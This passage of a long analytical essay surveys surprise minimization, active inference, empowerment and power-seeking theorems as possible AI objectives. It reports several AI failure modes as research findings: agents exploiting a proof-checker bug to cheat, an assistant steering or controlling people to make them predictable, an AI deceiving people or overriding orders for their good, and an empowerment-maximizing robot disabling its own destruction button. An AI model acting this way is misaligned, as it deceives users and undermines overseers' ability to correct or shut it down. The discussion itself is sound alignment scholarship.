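This formula includes the same information gain as G, and it also draws the agent toward states where it is less certain what it will observe. For an observation the agent has already made, it reduces to ordinary free energy, so they suggest one could argue that the principle requires it. But they leave open which formula, if any, the principle requires. Until someone settles that, we can't tell whether a mind values learning for its own sake just from knowing that it minimizes free energy. Even if it doesn't, it might still seek knowledge as a means to other goals.

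### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Glen Berseth and colleagues tested how far an agent can get on surprise avoidance alone. Their method in *SMiRL* fits a model to the states the agent has visited so far in an episode, and then rewards it for reaching states that the model considers likely:

r = log p(s).

With no other reward, the agents learned to play *Tetris* almost perfectly, because falling blocks make a neglected board messy and unpredictable. After 3,000 rounds of training, they no longer lost and did as well as agents rewarded for staying alive. In two scenarios based on the shooting game *Doom*, they learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and one on a pedestal learned to keep its balance while objects flew at it.

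Agents rewarded for novelty did badly on the same tasks. They piled up *Tetris* blocks in increasingly varied patterns, and the humanoids they controlled jumped off the cliff.

These environments suited the method because things go wrong in them unless the agent intervenes. The team measured this by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In *Tetris*, entropy was only 1.5 higher for novelty seekers than for random agents, but 11.9 lower for surprise avoiders. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, where less happens by itself, it was 17.2 higher for novelty seekers than for random agents and only 2.9 lower for surprise avoiders. The team expected its method to do poorly on most Atari games, since an agent in a stable world can avoid surprise by doing very little.

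Such an agent has no lasting preference for light or food, and learns what to expect from whatever has happened to it in the episode. It is therefore much closer to the agent in the dark-room objection than to Friston's. If *Tetris* had a pause button, pausing would probably reduce the agent's surprise even more than playing well.

An agent that avoids surprise can also miss situations that would surprise it less in the long run. In a maze with enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only by searching for doors that moved between episodes. It didn't explore enough to find the room until researchers added a reward for visiting new places. It then accepted more surprise early on and experienced much less later.

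Surprise minimization can also supplement another goal. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it, with a weight of about 0.12, to the reward of an agent that managed energy use. In simulation, energy use was more consistent than with the original reward alone.

Berseth's team also tried choosing the agent's expectations. Before a game of *Tetris*, they filled its memory with copies of a board they wanted to see. The reward formula stayed the same, but the agent now arranged its blocks to match the example, whether that was a box or a checkerboard.

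## Active inference as a plan for shared human and AI intelligence

Friston has also helped turn his theory into a plan for building AI. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), all affiliated with the company VERSES AI, propose a network of active inference agents, some human and some artificial, that model one another, exchange beliefs and reduce their uncertainty together. They call this shared intelligence, and they expect superintelligence to emerge from such a network, not from a single machine. If they are right, minds that minimize surprise would have a reason to understand people and cooperate with them.

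### How the network would work

The paper gives the example of someone locked in a large dark room who feels a tail, several legs and finally a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people who called out what they felt would reach that conclusion sooner, but they could combine their reports only because they all know what a trunk is. The paper describes this common knowledge as sharing part of a world model.

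Artificial agents would do the same with messages. Each message would contain probabilities, labeled with their subject and source. Each agent would attend to the messages it expected to learn most from. Machines from different makers would need a common language for this, so the paper calls for shared standards. It points to P2874, a "Spatial Web" standard that a working group of the engineering association IEEE was developing.

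The authors expect these agents to be curious because expected free energy rewards information gain. They expect the agents to be especially curious about each other, because other agents are a large part of what each one has to predict. They say AI will be closer to genuine intelligence when it asks people questions on its own initiative. However, Millidge, one of the authors, had argued two years earlier that the reward for information depends on which formula the designer chooses.

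### The roadmap and what has been built

The paper sets out five stages. The timeframes in the table come from the version dated January 2024.

| Stage | What the system does | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Optimizes a fixed objective, as in deep learning | Already existed |
| S1, sentient | Weighs information gain against its preferences when it plans | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Also considers what it will believe after it acts | 1 year |
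| S3, sympathetic | Takes the perspective of its users and of other AIs | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other machines | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only that a system responds to its senses. The authors equate S2 with human-level general AI and S4 with superintelligence.

The roadmap's schedule was very optimistic. Genewein and colleagues credit the recent success of AI to training ever larger models on more data, an approach the roadmap places at S0. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), including Friston, say in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that researchers have yet to develop active inference agents that can learn about others whose world models differ from their own. They do cite AXIOM, an active inference system that they say masters arcade games within 10,000 steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement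 learning needs. That claim concerns how efficiently one agent learns, and has little bearing on whether many agents would cooperate. VERSES AI (2026) announced in June that it was discontinuing its AI operations. The roadmap has therefore lost its main corporate backer, though we can infer little about the theory from this.

Work on perspective-taking is still at an early stage. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, a VERSES study, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) put two agents in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and gave each the goal of reaching the other's corner. When neither agent modelled the other's plans, both headed for the central square, collided and got stuck. When one modelled the other's beliefs and goals, it predicted that its partner would take the centre, so it went around. In a second task, both agents knew of the same apple, and the agent that modelled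 its partner left that apple alone and found another elsewhere.

Each agent in these tests could reach its goal without stopping the other from doing the same. Neither had any preference for avoiding collisions or for its partner's success. If there had been only one apple, the same ability to predict the other agent might have helped an agent reach it first.

### The safety argument

The ecosystems paper makes three claims that together form an argument for safety:

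1. People can inspect what these agents believe, because the agents represent their beliefs explicitly.
2. Agents that share a world model come to share aims.
3. Cooperation makes agents more predictable to one another, which lowers everyone's surprise.

The paper acknowledges that this leaves some dangers. It says technical means alone cannot resolve biased data or abuses of power, and it warns that networks could settle into relationships like those of predators and prey.

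### Inspecting beliefs

Explicit beliefs would make AI systems easier to audit. An auditor could check what probability a medical system assigns to a diagnosis and trace which evidence changed it. Active inference also represents preferences as probabilities, so an auditor could see how strongly a paperclip-making system preferred paperclips. This could reveal a dangerous goal before anyone switched the system on, but it would not make the goal safe.

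Inspection also gets harder if the agent chooses its own concepts. Da Costa and colleagues want agents to discover hidden variables and causes from data, and they allow agents to learn preferences too. An auditor might then find that a machine strongly prefers high values of variable 4,117 but not know what that variable represents. Its meaning could also change as the machine learned more.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes that agents hold their beliefs in natural language so that humans can oversee them directly. This would help if the agents used words as people do, but Friston and colleagues note that programs trained to write prompts for language models often produce strings that look like nonsense to people.

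### Shared beliefs and opposed aims

The claim that shared models produce shared aims relies on an ambiguity in the word "model". In active inference, an agent's full model includes its preferences, so two agents with identical models want the same things by definition. But the people in the room with the elephant share only beliefs about the world, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) keeps separate from an agent's goals.

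Suppose a farmer and a dam operator agree that opening a gate will certainly flood a valley. The farmer's preferences give a dry valley a probability of 0.95 and a flooded one 0.05, and the operator's give the reverse. In active inference, a flood then scores 3.00 nats for the farmer and 0.05 for the operator, where a higher score is worse. They already agree on the facts, so exchanging more beliefs would not bring them closer to agreeing on whether to open the gate.

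Genewein and colleagues describe AI agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The news spread quickly, and many agents used the trick. Others also knew about the bug but denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about active inference and alignment, is a founding member of the Gaia Consortium. The consortium wants to build a global, decentralized system for "collective sense-making and decision-making". Better sense-making may not settle the decisions, because residents who agree on what a new airport would do to their city can still disagree about whether to build it.

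Supporters can answer that agents who live together gradually come to share aims. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations converge on the same model and preferences, though perhaps only over evolutionary time. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* gives the example of a path worn across a park, which leads later walkers to take the same route. But the paper expects alignment among agents whose goals and environments are already similar enough, and that similarity is much of what a safety argument about AI would have to establish. Convergence could also mean that people adopt whatever preferences the machines have.

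### Understanding without caring

A more direct test separates predicting a partner from caring about it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that cooperate get 3 points each and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent chooses the action with the lowest

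G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other,

where G_self and G_other are the two players' expected payoffs with a minus sign, and λ is how much the agent cares about its partner. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, the advantage of cooperating in that round is

5λ − p − 1.

With λ at zero this is negative for every p, so better prediction cannot make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. An agent certain that its partner will cooperate needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate, while one certain that its partner will defect needs a λ above only 0.2, because it has less to gain by defecting.

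The researchers compared agents with and without a module that learns about the partner from its behaviour.

| Both agents in the pair | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Don't care (λ = 0), no learning about the partner | 0% | 100% |
| Don't care (λ = 0), learn about the partner | 0% | 96% |
| Care (λ = 0.6), learn about the partner | 95% | 0% |

When an agent that cared met one that learned but did not care, the caring agent kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it scored 4.99 points less per round. Its λ was fixed, so it could not stop caring even if it learned that its partner was exploiting it. People who trusted a machine because it understood them well could be exploited in the same way.

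Planning further ahead can partly substitute for caring about others. With λ at 0.3, agents that planned two rounds ahead instead of one raised their cooperation from 47 to 95 percent against a partner that copied their last move, and so rewarded cooperation and punished defection. Against a partner like themselves, which responded much less to their moves, they cooperated slightly less when they planned further ahead. An AI far more powerful than people might have little to fear from their retaliation, so foresight alone would give it less reason to cooperate.

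The game is very simple, and the researchers set λ by hand. Still, the result is good evidence that modelling other minds is not enough to produce concern for them.

### Whether cooperation lowers everyone's surprise

Friston and colleagues argue that minimizing surprise means making the world as predictable as possible, and that agents can do this by understanding one another. In Albarracin's experiment, however, pairs of agents that did not care about each other also became predictable, by defecting round after round. Each agent earned about 1 point per round, when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

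Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, prove that under certain conditions, the points where a group's free energy stops changing correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and mutual defection is the standard example. Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, simulated two- and three-player games and found that the players' combined expected free energy was not necessarily minimized. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* warns that groups may settle into states where a few agents control the rest to their detriment.

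Exchanging beliefs can go wrong even among agents with the same goal. Suppose Ann touches something and judges it four times as likely to be an elephant as not. She tells Ben, who hasn't touched it and takes her word for it. If Ben repeats this to Ann and she counts it as new evidence, her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, although neither has touched anything else. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), another VERSES study, shows that naively sharing conclusions can produce echo chambers and self-doubt, and proposes a method that reduces both.

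Genewein and colleagues offer a better reason to expect cooperation, at least from agents that seek knowledge. An agent can share what it knows without losing it, so knowledge is not scarce the way land is. But energy, computers and laboratories are scarce, so agents that willingly share discoveries might still compete for the resources needed to make them.

### Making people predictable

An agent that aims to reduce surprises from people can learn more about them or change them. Genewein and colleagues point out that even an AI that only answers questions has an incentive to steer its users toward questions with more predictable answers if its sole goal is to reduce its future prediction errors.

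For example, suppose half the questions are about arithmetic, which the system predicts perfectly, and half are about whether a share price will rise or fall, which it predicts no better than a coin flip would. Its average surprise is 0.5 bits per question. If it gets people to ask about arithmetic nine times in ten, its average surprise falls to 0.1 bits, although it knows no more about share prices than before.

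*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves a general version of this for deterministic worlds. An agent can predict something perfectly either by learning the hidden state that determines it or by gaining enough control to overwrite that state. To predict ten switches in a neighbour's house, someone could learn all ten settings, which takes 10 bits of memory, or break in and turn them all off, which takes enough power to act. So as an agent's power over people grew, controlling them could become the easier way to predict them.

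Active inference agents may have this incentive too. Da Costa and colleagues write expected free energy as the sum of risk, which is how far the expected future departs from the preferred one, and ambiguity, which is how unpredictable observations remain once the hidden state is known. They expect an assistant that minimizes ambiguity to ask clarifying questions. But if a person with a settled opinion still answers yes or no at random, the ambiguity is 0.69 nats per answer. An assistant could remove it by training the person always to give the same answer, and the formula does not distinguish this from asking a clearer question.

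Curiosity gives people only limited protection. An agent that values information gain has a reason to study people while they can still teach it something, but that reason weakens as it comes to understand them. Friston and colleagues say their network must safeguard people's individuality, since each person knows things nobody else does. But they also say that agents must limit their variety to stay predictable to one another, and they do not show that the balance between individuality and predictability would suit humans.

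### Protecting people from surprise

Da Costa and colleagues concede that empathy alone does not make an AI safe, since an adversary could use a good model of someone to deceive them. They therefore add a preference for the other person's well-being, which they define as

well-being = log P(d),

where d is what the person has experienced and P is the probability that the person's own model gives to it. Harm is the same quantity with a minus sign. In their sketch of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, the AI prefers futures in which the people it protects experience little harm in this sense. It would learn to obey orders because disobedience usually causes harm, and to preserve itself because it can't help anyone once it is gone.

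This puts concern for people into the AI's preferences, where Albarracin's results suggest it has to be. The problem is how harm is defined. Suppose a woman's model gives a week without visitors a probability of 0.05, so that such a week does her 3.00 nats of harm. If she spends years alone and comes to give it a probability of 0.95, the harm falls to 0.05 nats, although she still has no visitors. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem would stop the AI from isolating her suddenly, because she expects company, but not from gradually getting her used to being alone, if the AI looked far enough ahead for the later reduction in harm to outweigh the early harm.

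Da Costa and colleagues present the laws as an illustration and acknowledge that a benevolent AI might deceive people or override their orders for their own good. They recommend limiting what such an AI can do until it understands what benefits people better than people do themselves. Its overseers would then have to judge whether it understood this better than they did.

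## Empowerment and causal entropic forces

An AI can protect people's options more easily than their well-being, because options help with almost any goal, while protecting well-being requires knowing what is good for people. Researchers have proposed two quantities that an agent could maximize to keep options open. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. Causal path entropy measures how varied a physical system's possible futures are, and a causal entropic force pushes the system toward states with more varied futures. A mind that came to value either quantity would want freedom of action, or something close to it, for its own sake.

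### Empowerment

The researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states:

empowerment = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. Engineers use the same formula to calculate how many bits a telephone line can carry. For empowerment, the actions are the input and the resulting states are the output.

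Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose a robot on a large square grid can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay in place. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave the robot in place, so it can end up on one of only three squares, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

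| Starting square | Squares after one step | Empowerment | Squares after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

A robot that maximized this number would leave the corner, but it would not have to move at random once it got out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that the random actions that achieve the maximum differ from the ones an empowerment-seeking agent takes. The random actions serve only to score each position.

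Unreliable actions lower an agent's empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that an agent whose actions do nothing has zero empowerment. Options count in full even if the agent never uses them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) compare two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. The agent with the key can have more empowerment even if it never opens the door.

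Static on a television adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine what appears. But a remote control that selects any of 1,024 channels gives the agent 10 bits of empowerment in a single step, far more than open floor does, even if no channel is worth watching. The score also depends on how designers divide up actions and states. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, a sensor picks out the parts of the state that count, so changing channels would add nothing to the empowerment of a robot whose sensor left out the screen.

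### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from physics. A system in state X that heat jostles at random could follow many different paths over the next τ seconds. Its causal path entropy is the entropy of those paths,

S(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result in physical units. The causal entropic force is

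F = T ∇S(X, τ).

The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The force vanishes if the horizon τ is zero, if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same at every position.

Wissner-Gross and Freer added this force to four simulated systems. In the first, it pushed a particle in a box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In the second, the force acted only on a cart, which swung its hanging pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that the cart can easily swing an upright pole to any other angle.

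The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first, and then pushed the first one around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sat in separate compartments with an object out of reach. A string connected two handles to a bar that held the object. The discs lined up and pushed down on both handles together, which brought the object within reach.

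According to Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross conjectures that intelligent behaviour in general arises from an agent trying to secure its future freedom of action. Inside Science notes that this reverses the usual science fiction plot, in which machines become intelligent and then decide to take over. It also quotes Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute, who called the paper provocative and "not science as usual".

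Path entropy differs from freedom of action in that it also counts variety the agent can't control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) draws this distinction, explaining that empowerment measures only how strongly the agent's own actions affect its path. Suppose an agent can enter either a room with a noisy television or an equally large room with a set of tools. If the television counts as part of the system, path entropy may favour the first room because the static varies so much, while empowerment favours the second because the agent can control the tools.

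### Choices behind the demonstrations

Kappen (2013) argues in his reply, *Comment*, that the force in the paper's examples should be zero. If the random jostling is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy to a path, wherever the system is. A particle that receives 2 bits of randomness per step has a path entropy of 200 bits after 100 steps, whether it starts in the centre of the box or beside a wall. Path entropy then has no gradient, so no force pushes the particle to the centre.

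The walls don't change this, because the particle bounces off them elastically, and after a bounce its path is a mirror image of the one it would have taken without the wall. If the walls absorbed particles there could be a force, but then the walls would explain the behaviour. Kappen's calculation divides time into steps, which can be arbitrarily short, but in continuous time the path entropy is infinite. One could instead measure it relative to a reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

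Kappen allows that his calculation may fail for the two puzzles if parts of the system are hidden, though Wissner-Gross and Freer never say that their results depend on hidden parts. If he is right, their formula cannot explain the behavior of the particle or the pole, and something else in the simulations must have produced it.

Even if the force works as described, its results depend heavily on how Wissner-Gross and Freer set up each system. They chose which parts the force acted on. In the cooperation puzzle, they also chose masses and drag so that pulling together moved the object much harder than pulling alone, and starting positions so that the discs had to coordinate their timing. This is a reasonable way to test cooperation, but it made the object an unusually good source of new futures. If each compartment had held a pile of loose marbles, the discs might not have pulled the string.

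Wissner-Gross and Freer found interesting behaviour only when the horizon, τ, was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle, and when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own energy. Knowing only that a machine maximizes path entropy is therefore not enough to predict whether it will lift the pole.

The demonstrations show at most that a system built to diversify its futures can behave cleverly. They don't establish the converse, that intelligent systems will pursue open futures, which is what Wissner-Gross conjectures and what any forecast that advanced minds will come to value freedom of action also claims. They also can't show whether goals drift toward that value, because the discs had no other goal to start with.

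### Keeping options and using them

Suppose a paperclip maker can permanently turn a length of wire into any one of eight products. The wire gives it 3 bits of empowerment, and making a paperclip would leave it with none. If it wants paperclips, it makes one anyway, but if it wants empowerment for its own sake, it keeps the wire. It might then trade the wire for a tool that could make any of 64 products, which would give it 6 bits, but it would never make a product because the product was worth having, and anything it achieved besides holding options would be accidental.

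The two machines could usually behave the same way, since both would collect wire, energy and spare time. The difference appears when an agent can get what it wants by permanently giving up its options. Most people who save money eventually spend some of it, which suggests that they value the options it gives them as a means to other things. Showing that freedom of action is an attractor value would require finding agents that have other goals but have stopped giving up options to achieve them.

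### Power as a means

Theorems about power-seeking explain why agents with other goals would want to keep their options open. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Tarsney describes its setting as an agent that moves forever through a finite set of states, collects a reward in each, and gives later rewards less weight. Yang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that most reward functions favour maximizing future choices.

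For example, suppose an agent can go through a door to outcome A, or down a hallway to its choice of B, C or D. If its goals are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so, ignoring ties, it will take the hallway three times in four. It will then go on to whichever of the three it likes best, whereas an agent that valued having options for its own sake would stay in the hallway.

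Tarsney proves similar results with weaker assumptions about goals and environments. His expected-utility maximizers can face any finite series of choices and chance events, and they are certain their utilities will not change. Their utilities come from a random draw that favours no outcome, rules out no utility function, and has zero probability of producing an agent indifferent to everything.

He measures an agent's position by its lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. He defines greater power in four ways. In the table, an agent chooses between positions X and Y. Relabeling the lotteries means swapping outcomes, such as A for B.

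| Why X gives more power than Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | Chooses X more often than Y |
| X's lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and more | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| X's lotteries extend beyond a relabelled copy of Y's in every direction | Chooses X more often than Y |

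The second row might describe an agent that gained money or computing power and could then make any outcome slightly more likely.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful a tautology. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply agents will take risks for power. Suppose an agent would otherwise get one of four outcomes at random, and values one of them at 1 and the others at 0. The random outcome is worth 0.25 to it, so it would accept up to a 75 percent chance of a worthless outcome in exchange for a 25 percent chance of being able to choose. An agent that valued three of the outcomes at 1 would accept at most a 25 percent risk.

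Such differences also limit prediction. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions with four possible outcomes. In position X, an agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In position Y, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

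| | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

Agents that are easy to please prefer X, and agents that are hard to please prefer Y. Which position is more popular depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions don't determine that.

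The last row applies the channel capacity formula to Tarsney's example. Empowerment gives every position a score, so it is the sort of ranking that he rules out. An agent that is hard to please would choose the position with half the empowerment. Power in some of Tarsney's senses is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, but empowerment is not, at least by his definition.

Tarsney's results predict most when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximizer, and coming close to it is nearly as good. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want, the results may predict little. One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so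 each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer, he thinks one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's.

### Maximizing people's empowerment

The same formula can measure an AI's empowerment or its owner's, depending on whose actions are put into it. An AI that maximized its own empowerment might keep the only key to a room, but it would hand the key over if it maximized its owner's empowerment instead.

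Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the second idea to a 2017 paper in which Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules about empowerment, one of which is to keep humans' empowerment high. Later teams trained assistants to increase approximations of a person's empowerment. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to guess what the person wants.

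An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can still give them the wrong options. In one example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can let the person move toward the goals or let them flip seven switches that affect nothing they care about, but not both. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Moving toward the goals allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore offer the switches, and the person could not reach any of the four goals.

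Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also found disagreement without useless switches. They simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and a score based on how attainable the goals were ranked the situations rather differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals directly. A person's power is

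log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, and the sum is over all the goals they might have. A person who can choose between two certain goals has 1 bit of power. One who can reach each of four goals only half the time has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, so the assistant has a reason to make outcomes reliable.

They tested this on a small grid in which a locked door stood between a person and a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot had no information about this goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the grid was tiny and contained only one other agent.

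*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the measure further and compares it with Klyubin's. A robot that maximized Klyubin's measure, channel capacity, would give people as many choices as possible. The new measure allows for people's mistakes, so a robot that maximized it would offer a person of limited rationality β about e^β − 1 options, or roughly six if β is 2. If the person gave the wrong order a tenth of the time, this robot would typically ask for confirmation once before doing something permanent.

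Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. Although the robot values human power as a final goal, it would still have reasons to protect and strengthen itself. It would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it did research and shared the results, it could gain more power than the people it worked for, because they might not understand some of the results. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth led them to coordinate badly.

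### Bystanders

Helping one person can also take options away from another. Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment, measured from the user's actual behavior rather than as channel capacity, and checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. For comparison, they trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it. They tested 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

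| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximized user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its objective did not include the bystander's options. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never let it out.

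Giving the assistant more abilities did not always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that being able to move any box gave the assistant more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. The power to freeze the bystander did the most damage when the assistant was pursuing the user's inferred goal, perhaps because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment maximizer expected the bystander to move at random and planned around those movements.

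An obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Maximizing a simple sum can also reduce one person's empowerment if the other person's rises by more.

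Heitzig and Potham limit such trades by combining people's power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I),

where I is each person's power in bits. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and P is 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. The rule protects only the people in the robot's model, and Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human.

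## Complexity and cosmic evolution

Complexity can be a property of anything, including a forest or a galaxy that no agent has ever seen, whereas information gain depends on what an agent learns and empowerment on what it can do. Some thinkers believe that the universe has been growing more complex since it began and that intelligence continues the trend. On this view, an advanced mind might try to make the world more complex, whatever its builders wanted.

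The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave this view a religious form in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death. He thought matter had always been arranging itself into more complex and more conscious forms, and that minds would finally unite with God at what he called the Omega Point. Later writers have looked for a measurable trend.

### Energy rate density

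In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) measures complexity by energy rate density, the amount of energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is only about 2 ergs per second per gram. Living things have far less energy flowing through them, but their mass is so much smaller that their energy rate density is much higher.

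| System | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way, including dark matter | About 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants with the most efficient photosynthesis | About 10,000 |
| Animals | About 3,000 to 100,000 |
| Grey matter of a thinking human brain | Nearly 1,000,000 |
| Modern technological society | About 3,000,000 |
| Jet aircraft | About 30,000,000 |

The scores rise roughly in the order these systems appeared over some 14 billion years. Chaisson suggests that energy flow may have driven the trend, because systems that use a suitable amount of energy tend to survive. He distrusts measures based on information, partly because genomes give odd results. Humans, for example, have about 22,300 genes and apples about 57,000.

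Measuring complexity by energy flow also gives odd results. By Chaisson's figures, a jet aircraft is more than 30 times as complex as a brain. An electric kettle that draws 2,000 watts and weighs 2 kilograms when full scores 10 million, about three times as much as modern society. Vidal and Delahaye (2019), in *Universal Ethics*, object that a painting would have no complexity, since no energy flows through it. They also point out that the computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy has doubled about every 18 months since the 1960s. At that rate, a chip made 15 years after another of the same weight and power would do about 1,000 times as much computing but get the same score.

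Chaisson's figures are good evidence that newer systems tend to use more energy for their weight. Whether they are also more complex depends on the definition of complexity. A mind that valued energy use relative to weight might prefer simple devices that use a lot of power, such as kettles, to complex works such as symphonies.

### Functional information

The mineralogist Robert Hazen wanted a measure that would cover both living and non-living things, since he had come to see the division between them as false, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). He took up functional information, an idea from the biologist Jack Szostak. It starts with something a system can do, such as binding to a molecule, and measures how rare that ability is among all the possible arrangements of the system's parts:

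functional information = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of arrangements that perform the function at least as well as this one does.

Suppose someone can bend a piece of wire into 1,024 different shapes. If 64 of them can hold at least two sheets of paper together, a shape that holds exactly two has 4 bits of functional information. If only one shape can hold twenty sheets, it has 10 bits. A shape that holds no paper, such as a random tangle, has 0 bits because every shape does at least as well.

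In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Hazen and colleagues propose as a law of nature that a system's functional information increases over time if the system undergoes selection for one or more functions. Selection here includes reproduction, but it also covers arrangements that last because they are stable, keep a process going, or generate novelty. In a 2007 simulation by Hazen and Szostak, functional information rose as small programs mutated and were selected for their ability to carry out computations.

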